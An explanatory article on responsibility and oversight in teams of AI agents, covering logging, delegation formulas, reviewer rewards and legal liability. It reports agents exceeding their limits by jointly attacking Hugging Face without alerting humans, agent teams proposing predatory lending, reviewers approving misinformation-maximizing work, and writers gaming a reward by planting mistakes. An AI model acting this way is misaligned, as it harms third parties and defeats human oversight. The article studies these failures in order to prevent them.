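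An engineer could test the explanation by training two copies of the team and rewarding justified reports in only one. The test should include scenarios in which nothing is wrong, because overseers would soon ignore a team that reports everything. The researchers plan to try rewards for reporting.

The oversight scenarios are based on an incident in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and none alerted a human. According to Infobae, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active when the attack method emerged later joined in. The agents knew the attack was outside their task but thought it would be useful to help the group's research. Joining in therefore took effort and helped teammates, but it violated every agent's duty.

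### How a team can behave worse than its members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic and the research programmes MATS and Constellation compared single agents with teams built from the same model. They assigned roles through prompts and didn't train the teams on a shared reward, so the study concerns how agents divide responsibility, not how training makes them lazy.

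The 12 tasks set a business goal against ethics. Ten required consulting proposals for situations modelled on cases brought by US federal agencies. The other two required software: a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a policy for treating intensive-care patients that could save money by missing cases of sepsis. The ethics score for the proposals measured how well they followed principles Anthropic publishes for its models. For the software, it was based on the share of misinformation recommended or sepsis cases missed.

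Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than a single agent. When a bank asked how to increase its profits from new loans, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, on the grounds that this was predatory lending. The team designed a strategy aimed at customers in low-income areas. According to Infobae, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on scales from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

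Single agents refused more often, and a refusal could earn a perfect ethics score, but this explains only part of their lead over the teams. On the original ethics scale of 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points overall and by 2.27 points when the researchers left out refusals. Human raters judged 74 proposals and also scored the teams lower, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

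Shen and colleagues looked for explanations in the transcripts. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the whole plan. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their teammates ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer approved a strategy that maximized misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm.

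The agent that made the projections did its assigned duty, but nobody effectively took on judging the whole proposal. The reviewer failed in its duty to check. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may also make other agents check their own work less. If a writer's fault rate rises from 1% to 3% because it relies on a reviewer that catches half the faults, 1.5% of the work goes out faulty, compared with 1% without a reviewer. An auditor can test for this by comparing the writer's fault rate with and without a reviewer.

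The ethics gap isn't universal. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The two OpenAI models tested showed no general gap. The tasks also set the two goals against each other by design, so a team that pursues the business goal more effectively will often score lower on ethics. The study shows that a single agent's good behaviour may not carry over to a team, so an operator has to test the team itself.

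### Duties, records and rewards

An operator can start by writing down each agent's duties. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that whoever delegates a task should also specify the agent's authority, responsibility, role and boundaries. UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* reports similar advice from experts, who add that companies should define when a human has to step in. The teams that Shen and colleagues studied tended to drop any limit that wasn't written into a subtask, so a limit on the whole project belongs in every assignment. At least one agent should also have the duty to judge the finished work and the power to block it. That may not be enough, since simple review-based fixes didn't close the gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

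Logs help show who did what, but a list of actions can leave out who started them. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A asks agent B to do a task, and B uses an outside tool and receives sensitive data. If the log records only B's request to the tool, it doesn't show A's part. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions whose complete chain of responsibility is in the log. A score of 99% may still be poor if the missing 1% includes the action that caused the harm. When an agent reviews work, the log should also record which version the agent approved and which tests it ran.

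*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) goes further and divides responsibility along a chain of $k$ agents by formula. If $\alpha_j$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the task passes to agent $j$, the agent's weight is

$$w_j=\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_j\,(1-\alpha_{j+1})$$

The last agent keeps all the control that reaches it. The weights add up to 1 only if $\alpha_1=1$, although the paper claims they always do. If there are two agents, with $\alpha_1=0.8$ and $\alpha_2=0.5$, each gets a weight of 0.4, for a total of 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the share kept by whoever started the chain. The formula also gives no weight to an agent in the middle that passes on everything, so a coordinator could escape responsibility by handing a dangerous job to an unsuitable helper. These weights describe how control passed along the chain, not what each agent caused or whether it did its duty.

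Removal tests and planted faults fill part of that gap. The operator should repeat them whenever a model, prompt, tool or team structure changes, because a reviewer that worked well with one writer may miss another writer's mistakes. If there isn't time to test every agent, the operator should start with those that guard against the worst outcomes, even if they seldom affect the ordinary score.

A separate reward can teach an agent to check. Suppose half the pieces in a training set contain planted faults, and a reviewer gains 1 point for each fault it catches and loses 1 for each clean piece it rejects. Its average reward per piece is

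$$\tfrac12(d-f)$$

A reviewer that approves everything, rejects everything or chooses at random earns zero on average, while one that catches 80% of faults and rejects 5% of clean work earns 0.375. This reward should cover only faults that the auditor planted. If it also covered the team's own mistakes and the writer shared in it, the writer could gain by making easy mistakes for the reviewer to find. The reviewer may still learn only to recognize the auditor's style, so the final audit needs faults of a different kind.

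### Who answers for the team

Better tests of agents don't settle which person or company is responsible for an agent's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether responsibility should fall on the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organization that deployed the system, and leaves the question open. It argues that any answer depends on verified identities, which current systems lack.

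*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie each agent to a human owner. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and she can withdraw the permission if the agent misbehaves. An investigator could use the credential to establish that the agent was Alice's and whether it stayed within its limits. The credential would not show whether a reviewer had read anything before approving a trade.

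Harm can also occur when no agent is clearly at fault. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes failures that spread through a network of well-behaved agents, and attacks in which every component works as specified. In such cases, it would be hard to bring a legal claim based on a defective component. When the agents belong to several companies, each company controls only some of the agents and sees only part of what happened.

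*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, in its formal model, once agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold, there may be no party with enough involvement and knowledge to bear responsibility for an outcome. The paper presents this as a problem for every existing accountability framework. But the law can sometimes make a company pay for harm even if nobody there knew enough to be at fault, so the theorem is a stronger objection to blaming an individual than to holding a company liable.

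*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes as a model corporate law, under which a firm can be held liable as a single legal entity without dividing the blame among employees. If one company ran the team of agents, an injured customer could then claim compensation without first proving which agent failed. The company would still need to find the faulty agent to prevent the harm from recurring. If several companies' agents caused the harm together, someone would first have to decide which companies belong to the group.
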